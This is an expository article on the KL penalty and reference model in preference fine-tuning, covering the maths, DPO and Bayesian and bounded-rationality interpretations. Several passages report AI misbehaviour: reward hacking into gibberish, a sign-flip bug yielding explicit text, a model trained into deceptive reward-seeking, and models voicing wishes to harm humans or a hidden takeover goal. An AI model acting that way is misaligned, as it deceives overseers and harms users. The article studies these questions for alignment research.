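# The normative role of the reference model in preference fine-tuning

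## What is the reference model, and how does the penalty for leaving it work?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers start with a model that already writes fluent text, show people pairs of its answers, record which answer in each pair they prefer, and adjust the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most forms reward the model for answers that people are likely to prefer and penalize it for moving away from the reference model, which is a frozen copy of an earlier version of the same model.

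Because of the penalty, the finished model depends on what the reference model was likely to write as well as on what the people surveyed preferred. When two answers earn the same reward, training pushes the model to favor the one the reference model gave more often.

The literature sometimes describes the penalty as keeping the model close to "the pretrained model", as in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The phrase is usually a little loose, because in most work since then the reference model is a pretrained model that developers have further trained to imitate good answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines it that way, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses the same convention.

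There are exceptions. For most of their summarisation models, Ziegler and colleagues used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, as the reference model without any further supervised training. For story continuation, they first trained it on a collection of books. In both cases they also sharpened its probabilities before freezing it, making likely words even likelier. Developers choose the reference model, and sometimes build one for the purpose. When Rafailov and colleagues had no suitable reference model, they made one by training on the answers that people had preferred.

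### From text prediction to a reward

A pretrained model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Lambert (2026) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base produces George W. Bush's name, followed by text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the numbering of calendar years. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

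Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect example prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate them. By Lambert's count, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 used roughly ten thousand examples, mostly from human writers, while Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them generated by other language models. So a reference model taken from this stage reflects somebody's decisions about how an assistant should answer, even before anyone has compared two answers.

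Developers then collect comparisons by sampling two or more answers to the same prompt and asking a person to pick the best. Ziegler and colleagues had tried asking for ratings on an absolute scale, but people could not give them consistently. Choosing is easier, though labellers still often disagree. When labellers in that study picked the happiest of four story continuations, two labellers agreed 38% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random picking.

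To turn these choices into a number that training can increase, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer y has a score r(y), and the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Developers adjust it until the formula's probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

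### The penalised objective

The model in training is the policy: for each prompt, a probability distribution over possible answers. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives answer y, and ref(y) for the probability under the reference model. The usual measure of how far one has moved from the other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π, ref) = sum over all answers y of π(y) × log(π(y) / ref(y))

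The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. As Lambert points out in *Lecture 10*, it is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because the order of the two distributions matters. The divergence averages over the policy's answers, so it is large when the policy often gives answers that the reference model would almost never give. It grows much less when the policy stops giving answers that the reference model gave occasionally.

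Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. A policy that always answers A has a divergence of 0.36 nats from the reference model, and one that always answers C has a divergence of 3.00 nats.

Preference fine-tuning then looks for the policy that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π, ref)

The anchor strength, β, is how much reward is subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference model. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the reference model and the less it can change to increase reward.

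A training run estimates the divergence from one sampled answer at a time, because there are far too many possible answers to sum over. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and the program computes the logarithm of the answer's probability under the policy and under the reference model. The first logarithm minus the second is the estimate. The program multiplies it by β and subtracts the result from the score. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* applies the penalty at each token but the reward only at the last.

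### Which policy wins

If the policy could be any distribution at all, the best one has an exact formula. The derivation, which Rafailov and colleagues set out in full, is short. Put both terms under one average, for a single prompt:

sum over y of π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y) / ref(y))]

Dividing by −β turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum:

sum over y of π(y) × [log(π(y) / ref(y)) − r(y)/β]

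Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the bracket is a single logarithm, log(π(y) / (ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β))). Its denominator is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to one. So let Z be its sum over all answers, and define

tilt(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The quantity to minimise becomes KL(π, tilt) − log Z. The policy π doesn't affect Z, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so the best policy is tilt itself. Lambert calls it the "reward-tilted reference". It is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

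Suppose A, B and C in the example have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would then pick C over A 88% of the time. The tilted policies are as follows.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 1.11 |
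| β = 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 2.00 | 2.99 |

At β = 1, the tilted policy scores 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56. Keeping the reference model unchanged would score 0.35. Always giving the best answer, C, would score 2 − 3.00 = −1.00, because the penalty for diverging from the reference model exceeds the reward.

β sets how much extra reward an answer needs to make up for being less likely under the reference model. In the reference model, A is 14 times as likely as C. C's reward is higher by 2, so the tilt multiplies its odds against A by exp(2/β). To become as likely as A, C needs a reward lead of β × log 14, or about 2.64β. Its lead of 2 is therefore too small at β = 1, but more than enough at β = 0.5, where it needs only 1.32.

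Because the formula multiplies by the reference probability, a fourth answer, D, with a reference probability of zero would stay at zero whatever its reward. A policy that gave D any probability would have infinite divergence from the reference. Language models rarely assign an exact zero, so in practice D's reference probability would more likely be very small. If it is one in a million and D's reward is 10, five times C's, D's probability rises to about 1.2% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.5. The choice of β can therefore largely determine how often the policy gives a rare but excellent answer.

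The values of β in use look small. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* uses 0.05, and 0.0325 with its largest reward models. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.03 and 0.1 for summarisation. These figures aren't directly comparable, since reward models differ in scale. At β = 0.05, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by about 485 million. The reference model still matters at such settings, because the probability of a long answer is a product over hundreds of tokens. Twenty tokens that are each 2.7 times less likely than the alternative under the reference model are enough to cancel that factor.

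The formula also describes the policy that training moves toward, which training may not reach. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the reward of the best possible policy for a small model with a known reward function, and compared it with the reward that training achieved. A clear gap remained after two million sampled continuations, but longer training mostly closed it.

### A price or a budget

Developers could instead set a KL budget, a fixed limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model, and maximise reward within it. Both approaches give the same set of policies. In the example, the β = 1 policy has a reward of 0.81 and a divergence of 0.25 nats. If another policy had a higher reward without exceeding 0.25 nats, it would also have a higher reward after the penalty, and the β = 1 policy would not be the best at β = 1. The β = 1 policy is therefore also the best under a budget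 of 0.25 nats. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove this and the converse, that every best policy under a budget is also a best policy for some β. In the example, a budget of 3.00 nats or more has no effect, because always answering C, which maximises reward, stays within it, and the matching β is zero.

When the rewards change, a penalty keeps β fixed, while a budget keeps the limit on divergence fixed. Doubling every reward in the example with β still at 1 gives the β = 0.5 row of the table, with more than four times the divergence. Under a budget of 0.25 nats, doubling the rewards would not change the policy. A single β also lets the policy move further from the reference model on prompts where the reward model scores answers very differently, and leaves it exactly at the reference model where all answers score the same.

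Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, they therefore set a target divergence of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for cheerful writing. A controller raised β by up to 2% a step when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below. According to Lambert, practitioners have since returned to a small fixed β, and many recipes for training models to reason use no penalty at all.

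### The reference model inside DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, but it keeps the penalty.

The method runs the formula for the tilted policy backwards. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β × log(tilt(y) / ref(y)) + β × log Z

Every policy is thus the best policy for some reward, and one can read that reward off by comparing the policy with the reference model. In the example at β = 1, the logarithms of the ratios are −0.56 for A, 0.44 for B and 1.44 for C: the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, all shifted down by log Z. The shift is harmless because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences. Put the expression into that model and Z cancels, which matters a good deal, since computing Z for a real language model is too expensive.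 With w for the answer a person preferred and l for the one they rejected, what remains is

P(w preferred to l) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [log(π(w) / ref(w)) − log(π(l) / ref(l))]))

DPO trains the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit. The loss has no separate penalty term, but the reference model appears in it for every pair.

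The reference model serves as the formula's zero point. When training starts from the reference model, both ratios initially equal one, so the formula gives 50% for every pair, even one where the reference model already strongly favoured the answer that people chose. To fit the comparisons, the policy has to favour that answer by more than the reference model did. The supporting theorem also needs the reference model to give every answer a nonzero probability, for the same reason that kept D at zero above.

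### Where the penalty came from

The penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises a reward while staying close to a given policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to networks that generate sequences, specifically melodies and descriptions of molecules. They trained a network on existing data, froze a copy as the "prior policy", and trained a second copy to earn rewards while staying close to the frozen one. A network trained only on data wrote tunes that wandered. But the music theory rules that supplied the reward were incomplete, and a network trained on them alone would lose much of what it had learned from real tunes. Combining the two meant that neither the data nor the rules had to be a perfect measure of a good melody.

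*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) then applied the penalty to dialogue, training chat models on signs of approval in recorded conversations. Models trained with the penalty kept to plausible language and became more polite and cheerful, while models trained with ordinary Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, drifted away from the language they had started with.

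Ziegler and colleagues adopted the penalty in the same year and gave three purposes for it. It keeps the policy's answers varied, and it keeps them within the range of text where the reward model's scores are meaningful. For their story continuations, the penalty was also part of the task, because they asked labellers to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they trained a model to write cheerful continuations without the penalty, it produced strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly" for every story, and the classifier that supplied the reward rated them 99.97% positive. Rewarding variety directly, without a reference model, produced different gibberish with an equally good score.

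Later work gave similar reasons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, added the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the model near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate, and keeps its answers varied.

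An accident in the 2019 work shows the limits of these reasons. A bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so that training favoured the lowest-rated text while still keeping it close to natural language. The instructions had told labellers to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, and overnight the model learned to write nothing else, in fluent prose. The penalty preserved the language but had no bearing on whether the result was any good.

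The gibberish experiment is good evidence that the penalty can help training work with a reward of that sort, but that answers an engineering question, not whether the reference model ought to influence the result. In the example at β = 1, A remains the most common answer although people would choose C over it 88% of the time, and the only thing in A's favour is that the reference model gave it a probability of 0.70. One could defend that outcome by saying that the reference model is a prior belief about which answers are good, that it is a default and leaving it has drawbacks, that staying near it protects against a wrong reward, or that it is a status quo that deserves deference.

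## Can the reference model be read as a prior belief?

The formula for the tilted policy has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs given new evidence. To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply the prior probability of each possibility by its likelihood (how probable the evidence would be if that possibility were true), then rescale the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior probabilities. In the tilted policy, the reference probability takes the place of the prior, and exp(reward/β) takes the place of the likelihood.

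Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the right way to understand the KL penalty is to treat the reference model as a prior belief. A later textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes the reference model as both "a language prior and a trust region". A trust region is the zone in which an optimiser can rely on its estimates.

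### What happens without a prior

If developers drop the penalty and maximise expected reward alone, the best policy gives the highest-scoring answer every time, because any probability on a worse answer lowers the average reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They cite earlier work in which models trained this way lost fluency and variety in tasks from translation to writing code.

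Better exploration would not prevent the collapse, since training would still converge on the best answer even if every possible answer were sampled. Korbak and colleagues add that a perfect reward would not prevent it either, and that even then nobody would want a model that produced only the best text.

The value of a full distribution over outputs is easy to accept for stories but harder to accept for questions with a right answer. In a footnote, they grant that someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the best one. They still see value in a full distribution, because a model's probabilities can show how uncertain it is and because its most probable output is often poor. The second reason gives little support here, though, since the most probable output can be quite different from the one with the highest reward.

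### How the penalty becomes part of an inference

The derivation comes from control as inference, a framework that treats choosing a good action as inferring which action was probably taken, given that it was optimal. Korbak and colleagues set the probability that an answer y is optimal to exp(r(y)). A probability can't exceed one, so rewards must be zero or negative. In the running example, subtracting 2 from every reward gives −2 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C, and changes nothing else.

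Now draw one answer from the reference model, and suppose you learn only that it is optimal. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it was y:

P(y given optimal) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)) / P(optimal)

Here P(optimal) is the chance that a random answer from the reference model is optimal, which is about 0.24 in the example.

| Part of the inference | Part of the training objective | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
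| Prior | Reference probability | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood of "optimal" | exp(reward) | 0.14 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Posterior | Tilted policy at β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 |

For a real language model, there are too many answers to compute the posterior directly. Variational inference is a standard way around this: take a distribution that one can adjust, and adjust it until it is as close as possible to the posterior. In preference fine-tuning, that distribution is the policy π. At β = 1, the Z in the formula for the tilted policy is P(optimal), and the tilted policy is the posterior. The earlier derivation therefore gives

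expected reward − KL(π, ref) = log P(optimal) − KL(π, posterior)

P(optimal) doesn't depend on the policy, so raising the penalised objective moves the policy closer to the posterior. In the example, log P(optimal) is −1.44. The unchanged reference model scores −1.65, so it is 0.21 nats from the posterior. The tilted policy scores −1.44, the same as log P(optimal).

On this account, the reward term supplies the evidence and the KL penalty supplies the prior. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses the result to compare training methods by their reward minus the KL penalty, because that figure tracks distance from the posterior. The figure can rank two policies, but without knowing P(optimal) one can't tell how far the better policy is from the posterior.

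Korbak and colleagues also conclude that developers can first choose the distribution they want and then decide separately how to approximate it. If a chatbot must never curse, for example, the target is the reference model with the probability of every cursing answer set to zero and the remaining probabilities rescaled. Developers can sample from that target without any training by drawing answers from the reference model until one contains no curses.

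Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, apply the same idea to agents built on models whose weights they can't change, treating the fixed model as the prior. They run several attempts at a task in parallel and use a small trained model to predict which will earn high rewards, dropping weak attempts and copying promising ones. In simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks, this method beat prompting alone and, with enough computation, models trained by reinforcement learning.

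### How much the evidence counts

The derivation sets β to 1. Korbak and colleagues say that any other value can be absorbed into the reward, which is algebraically correct. But a likelihood needs a definite scale, and changing β changes that scale. At β = 0.5 the likelihood is exp(2r), the square of the original, so the same evidence counts twice. In the example, applying Bayes' rule twice gives 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52, which is the β = 0.5 policy from the earlier table. At β = 2 the evidence has half its original weight.

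Statisticians call such a result a tempered posterior. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, describes the tilted policy as a generalised Bayes update and exp(reward/β) as a "pseudo-likelihood". Fan cautions that practical training algorithms may not reach this optimum.

The Bradley–Terry model gives rewards a natural scale. The exponential of the gap between two rewards is the odds that a person prefers one answer to the other, and for C over A those odds are about 7.4 to 1. At β = 1, the policy's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by these preference odds. At β = 0.05, the value in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the reference model's odds are multiplied by the twentieth power of the preference odds, as though twenty independent pieces of evidence had each favoured C by 7.4 to 1. Developers don't choose 0.05 by counting evidence, and Korbak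 and colleagues concede that their account offers limited guidance on choosing such settings.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that developers could ask people how probable it is that an answer has some property, such as being harmless, and use the logarithm of that probability as the reward. With β at 1, fine-tuning would then be an ordinary Bayesian update on the answer having that property.

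The reference model also differs from an ordinary prior belief, which matters less and less as a person gathers independent evidence. In preference fine-tuning, more comparisons make the reward model more accurate but don't change β. If developers surveyed a million people instead of a thousand and again found that 88% preferred C to A, the policy at β = 1 would still give A 40% of the time and C 21%, whereas a person who had merely started out believing that A was better would have changed their mind.

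### What people write and what they think is good

The reference probabilities would be a belief about quality only if common answers tended to be better. The posterior gives the probability of each answer, given that it was drawn from the reference model and was optimal. A has the highest posterior probability because the reference model produces it so often, although it has only about a one-in-seven chance of being optimal. Someone deciding what to say would want to know which answer is best, and in this example that is C.

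A pretrained model learns what people tend to write. In the doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) says that imitating internet text is at odds with human preferences, because the text contains insults, private information and falsehoods that people would not want a model to repeat. Suppose a reference model repeats a popular misconception nine times as often as it gives the correction. The correction then needs a reward about 2.2β higher than the misconception's to become equally likely after fine-tuning. The required difference depends on how often the misconception appears, whether or not anyone would defend it on reflection.

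After supervised fine-tuning, though, the reference model is more than a record of web text. Korbak describes alignment as a series of updates in which each stage's posterior becomes the next stage's prior. This strengthens the case for treating the reference model as a belief about quality, at least for the kinds of requests the supervised examples cover, but the series still begins with frequencies in text.

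A commenter in an online discussion of the 2022 paper called staying close to the original distribution "more of a hack" and proposed describing more accurately what one cares about, then optimising that. Korbak offers two replies in *Aligning language models at Anthropic*, a page of collected comments.

One reason to read the reference model as a prior is that web text may already be roughly in line with human preferences, so that the reward only has to adjust it. That should be easier than teaching good behaviour from nothing, since the reward model would need to be accurate only on text resembling web text. How well web text fits people's preferences is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies with the kind of preference. Frequency is very good evidence that "These These These sound flowed instantly" is bad prose. It is much weaker evidence about which of two fluent answers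 to a disputed moral question is better, yet the penalty per nat of divergence from the reference model is the same in both cases.

Korbak's other reply is that a perfect reward model is unrealistic, and that a good Bayesian would not trust one blindly. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it doesn't require the reference model to be a belief about which answers are good. It would work equally well if the reference model only marked out the text on which the reward model is reliable. The thesis combines the two ideas in the phrase "human prior as a safety constraint". Korbak writes that internet text carries a lot of information about what people implicitly want, and that staying near it could keep an agent's behaviour understandable and rule out actions no human would consider. Korbak presents this as a hope and does not test it.

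### A decision-maker or a model of text

Korbak traces much of the disagreement to what people want a language model to be. If they want a decision-maker that acts in the world, training on text is a step towards building one, and staying close to the original distribution may be useful only as a means. Closeness to human knowledge and ways of reasoning may be valuable in itself if they want a conversational source of knowledge and common-sense reasoning.

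In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, where the agents are decision-makers, Hwang and colleagues set out to sample from a posterior, but they note that in practice, including in their own experiments, one may want only the single best attempt. It's hard to see what an agent buying a specified product would lose by keeping only that attempt. The case for a full distribution is stronger when many answers are acceptable and users benefit from seeing different ones, or when the model's job is to represent what people might say.

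The KL penalty may do little to preserve variety in practice. When a checker marks each answer right or wrong, the policy that maximizes reward minus the penalty keeps the reference model's odds between any two right answers. In experiments with such rewards, however, *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that models trained with the usual KL penalty settled on a single style of solution. Models kept several styles when training swapped the two distributions in the penalty, so that the divergence was averaged over the reference model's answers.

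One possible reason is that the penalty for dropping a correct method is small. If the reference model uses two correct methods equally often, a policy that uses only one of them lowers the objective by just β × log 2, or about 0.035 points of reward at β = 0.05. Small imperfections in training could easily outweigh that difference.

A larger β can help preserve diversity, but on some tasks it lowers the success rate. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested penalties on a model with half a billion parameters and compared them with replay, a method that keeps training on correct solutions found earlier. On a task called PantryPlan, where the reference model started with a diversity score of 0.91, a penalty with β = 0.3 gave a score of 0.93, against 0.56 for replay. The model trained with the penalty also found a correct answer within eight attempts slightly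 more often. On a task called MathIR, the same β cut the rate of success within eight attempts to 21%, while replay reached 82%.

### Keeping the model a predictor

Hubinger and colleagues give a different reason to want a posterior. They treat a pretrained model as a predictor of what text the world would produce. A prompt conditions that prediction, so the model continues the prompt in the way the text would probably continue if it had really appeared somewhere. Fine-tuning with a reward could impose less direct conditions, such as that the text meets certain criteria.

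"Conditioning Predictive Models" calls the idea that RLHF conditions a pretrained predictor the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, and judges it "plausible, but uncertain". It warns that training might instead turn the predictor into an agent that pursues reward, possibly by deception. If the model remains a predictor, developers can reason about whose behaviour it is predicting and try to choose a safe condition, but changing the condition would not give them the same assurance of safety if the model has become an agent. The KL penalty matters because, in Korbak and colleagues' result, the optimum under the penalty is the original predictor updated on the reward. Without the penalty, the update is infinitely strong.

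On this defence, the reference model is valuable because a predictor may be easier for people to understand than an agent, which doesn't require common text to be good text. But the defence applies most directly when the reference model is the pretrained model or close to it. Hubinger and colleagues expect supervised fine-tuning to be mostly harmless when its data resembles pretraining data. They worry about training on a model's own outputs, which could lead the model to predict AI systems instead of people. Tülu 3's supervised examples came mostly from other language models, so a reference model trained on them raises a similar concern.

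The mathematics doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true. Korbak separates the result about the optimum from the stronger claim that models trained in practice behave like conditioned predictors. Hubinger and colleagues point out that models trained with RLHF often lose variety in ways that a true posterior would not, and take this as a hint that the models may differ from a true posterior in other ways.

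A reward can also fit several conditions. Training for helpfulness could lead the model to predict a very helpful AI, or an AI pretending to be helpful. If both give equally rewarded answers during training, the reward can't distinguish them, and their relative probability after training depends on how probable each was under the prior.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this version of the Bayesian reading in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a pretrained model has learned to simulate many characters, and that later training raises or lowers the probability of hypotheses about one of them, the Assistant. For example, models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests have later expressed a wish to harm humans. On this account, slipping flaws into someone's code is evidence of a malicious character. When researchers changed the prompts to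 ask for insecure code explicitly, this effect disappeared, because the Assistant was then just following instructions.

This goes beyond the result from Korbak and colleagues, in which each prompt has its own posterior, so rewards for code would leave answers to other prompts unchanged. It is a claim about how networks generalise, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete it is. They also give an example of frequency without endorsement. When a reply from Claude Opus 4 began with text about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to give the goal as making paperclips, which is common in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that later training had encouraged that goal.

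### Why this prior?

Bayes' rule works with any prior. A uniform prior gives A, B and C a third each. The penalty then just rewards variety, and at β = 1 the policy gives C 67% of the time. For real text a uniform prior would be a poor choice, because almost every possible string of tokens is gibberish. That is a good reason to start from a fluent model, but many models are fluent. If another fluent model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, updating it on the same rewards produces a policy that gives C 78% of the time, compared with 21% for the original reference model. The two updates are equally coherent, so choosing between them requires an independent reason to think one model's probabilities are a better guide to what is worth saying.

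## Can the penalty be justified as a cost of deliberation?

A default can deserve weight even if it isn't a good guide to anything, provided that departing from it takes a lot of time or effort. Someone with ten seconds to order lunch will probably have the usual, even if they don't think it's the best dish on the menu. Economists call choice under such limits bounded rationality. The information-theoretic version subtracts a penalty for deliberation from expected utility, and the resulting formula is the penalised objective of preference fine-tuning.

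Under the standard theory of rational choice, an agent should take the action with the highest expected utility, but the theory ignores the cost of finding that action. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, give the example of someone with savings to invest, who can't research the options forever because waiting loses money. In their theory, an agent begins with a default policy, which gives each option a probability before any deliberation. Deliberation moves probability towards better options, and the agent loses utility in proportion to the KL divergence of the new policy from the default.

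*Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) describes the same agent as having limited resources, which let it deviate from its prior strategy by only a certain number of bits (a bit is about 0.69 nats). As in fine-tuning, one can replace this limit with a penalty for each bit of deviation.

### Why the cost takes this form

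Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, derive the cost from a simple model of search. The agent draws options at random from its default until one falls in a target set. If the target has probability p under the default, this takes 1/p draws on average. They then require three things of a cost:

- It depends only on p, and changes continuously with it.
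- Less probable targets cost more.
- When the agent splits a decision into steps, the costs of the steps add up to the cost of the whole.

Because the probabilities of successive steps multiply, the last requirement means that the cost of p × q must equal the cost of p plus the cost of q. Only a logarithm has this property, so the cost must be −β log p for some positive β.

In the running example, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The deliberation cost of choosing C in one step is log 20, or 3.00 nats. An agent could instead rule out A first. The remaining options have a total probability of 0.30, so this step takes 1.20 nats. C then has a probability of one in six, so choosing it over B takes another 1.79 nats. The total is again 3.00 nats, which is also the KL divergence of a policy that always answers C. For policies that leave several options open,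 the same requirements lead to the general KL formula.

Justifying the KL penalty as a cost of deliberation depends mostly on assuming additivity, meaning that the cost of a decision equals the sum of the costs of its steps. In *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, Gottwald and Braun (2019) start with the weaker requirement that the cost rises whenever deliberation makes the agent more certain relative to its default. Many measures satisfy this requirement, including one based on squared distance. Gottwald and Braun prove that for a large family of these measures, the f-divergences, splitting a decision into steps never raises the total cost and can lower it. KL divergence is the only additive cost, apart from a choice of units.

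They suggest that KL divergence may therefore measure the minimum processing that any procedure would require. Suppose an agent must find one option among 16 that are equally likely. Drawing at random takes 16 draws on average. If the agent can instead halve the options four times, with two draws on average for each halving, it needs only eight. The KL divergence is four bits in both cases.

Additivity is therefore a sensible requirement for a theoretical minimum, but a doubtful one for the resources actually used. Doubling the number of draws adds 0.69 nats to its logarithm whether the increase is from 4 to 8 or from 400 to 800, but the second increase takes a hundred times as much extra computation.

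### What a decision is worth

Expected utility minus the priced divergence from the default is the free energy:

free energy = expected utility − β × KL(policy, default)

The name "free energy" comes from thermodynamics, where it means the part of a system's energy that can do work. Ortega and Braun also use physics to motivate the cost. They represent uncertainty about a position with a gas particle in a box. Compressing the box reduces that uncertainty, and the work required is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the initial volume to the final volume.

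With reward as the utility and the reference model as the default, maximising free energy gives the tilted policy. Notation differs between papers, however. Gottwald and Braun write β for the inverse of anchor strength, so their β of 20 is an anchor strength of 0.05, and a large β in their papers means an agent with plenty of resources. Ortega and colleagues (2015) write α for the inverse, whereas Ortega and Braun (2011) write α for anchor strength itself. Here β always means anchor strength.

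The highest free energy an agent can reach is β log Z, where Z is the sum that normalises the tilted policy. Ortega and colleagues call it the certainty equivalent of the decision, meaning the guaranteed utility that the agent would value as much as facing the choice, after accounting for the cost of deliberation. In the example, it is 0.56 at β = 1 and 0.83 at β = 0.5. As β grows without limit, the agent has no resources to deliberate, so it acts on its default and values the decision at the default's average reward of 0.35. As β falls to zero, so does the cost of deliberation, and the agent always picks C, which raises the value to 2.

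Certainty equivalents also let an agent plan in steps. Suppose it first decides whether to rule out A and later chooses between B and C. At β = 1, the later choice is worth 1.25 to the agent, compared with 1.17 if it left that choice to the default. If the agent treats 1.25 as the reward for ruling out A, deciding in two steps leads to the same policy as deciding in one. This is convenient for language models, which build an answer one token at a time.

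### Control as a departure from what would happen anyway

The default has a physical meaning in KL control, the branch of control theory from which Jaques and colleagues took the penalty. In *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, Todorov (2009) considers an agent that moves through a series of states and incurs a cost q in each. The system's passive dynamics are the probabilities with which it would move from state to state if nobody controlled it. The agent can change these probabilities, but each step then adds a cost equal to the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the passive ones.

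Todorov illustrates this with a coin toss in which heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing. The passive dynamics are a fair coin, which has an expected cost of 0.5. An agent could make the coin always land tails, but the KL cost would be log 2, or 0.69. The best it can do is bias the coin so that heads comes up 27% of the time, for a total cost of about 0.38.

The KL cost makes longer problems much easier to solve. Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from state x onwards. In an ordinary control problem, v(x) is the minimum, over all possible actions, of the immediate cost plus the expected v of the next state. This is the Bellman equation, and solving it usually means searching over actions again and again. With a KL cost, the minimum has an exact formula, which is the tilted policy again: the passive probability of each next state, multiplied by exp(−v) for that state and rescaled.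 Substituting this into the Bellman equation gives

exp(−v(x)) = exp(−q(x)) × sum over next states x′ of p(x′ given x) × exp(−v(x′))

Here p is the passive probability. If we treat exp(−v) as the unknown, its value in each state is a weighted sum of its values in other states, with weights known in advance. The problem is then a set of linear equations, which a computer can solve without searching over actions. On a map of 190,914 internet routers, Todorov's method found shortest paths about five times as fast as standard dynamic programming.

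Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, work with whole paths instead of single steps. Under optimal control, the probability of each path is its uncontrolled probability multiplied by exp(−cost of the path), then normalised. A path that the uncontrolled system could never take therefore keeps a probability of zero. This is appropriate in a physical system, since it stops the agent from planning to jump straight to its goal.

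For some physical systems, the KL cost also corresponds to effort that an agent actually exerts. Todorov shows that when the control is a force on an object subject to random disturbances, the KL divergence equals the usual energy cost, which is proportional to the square of the force. The default is what the object does when nobody pushes it, so departing from it requires force.

The reason for using KL divergence in other problems is weaker. Todorov's shortest-path method makes the state costs so large that the KL cost hardly affects the answer. The KL term there is a mathematical aid, and its influence on the result is unwelcome. Making a problem easier to solve is a good engineering reason to use a penalty, but it doesn't show that the solution should stay near the default.

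### Paying in draws

The resource reading is strongest for sampling from a language model, because each sample takes compute. Suppose a developer has only the frozen reference model and a way to score its answers. Ortega and colleagues show how to produce the tilted policy by rejection sampling, without training. The developer draws an answer, accepts it with probability exp((r − highest reward)/β), and draws again if it is rejected.

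In the example with β = 1, the acceptance probabilities are the likelihoods from the Bayesian reading, which give a random draw a 24% chance of acceptance, so the developer needs about 4.2 draws per accepted answer. At β = 0.5, the sampler rejects more draws, and the developer needs 10.3. As β approaches zero, the sampler accepts only C, which takes 20 draws on average.

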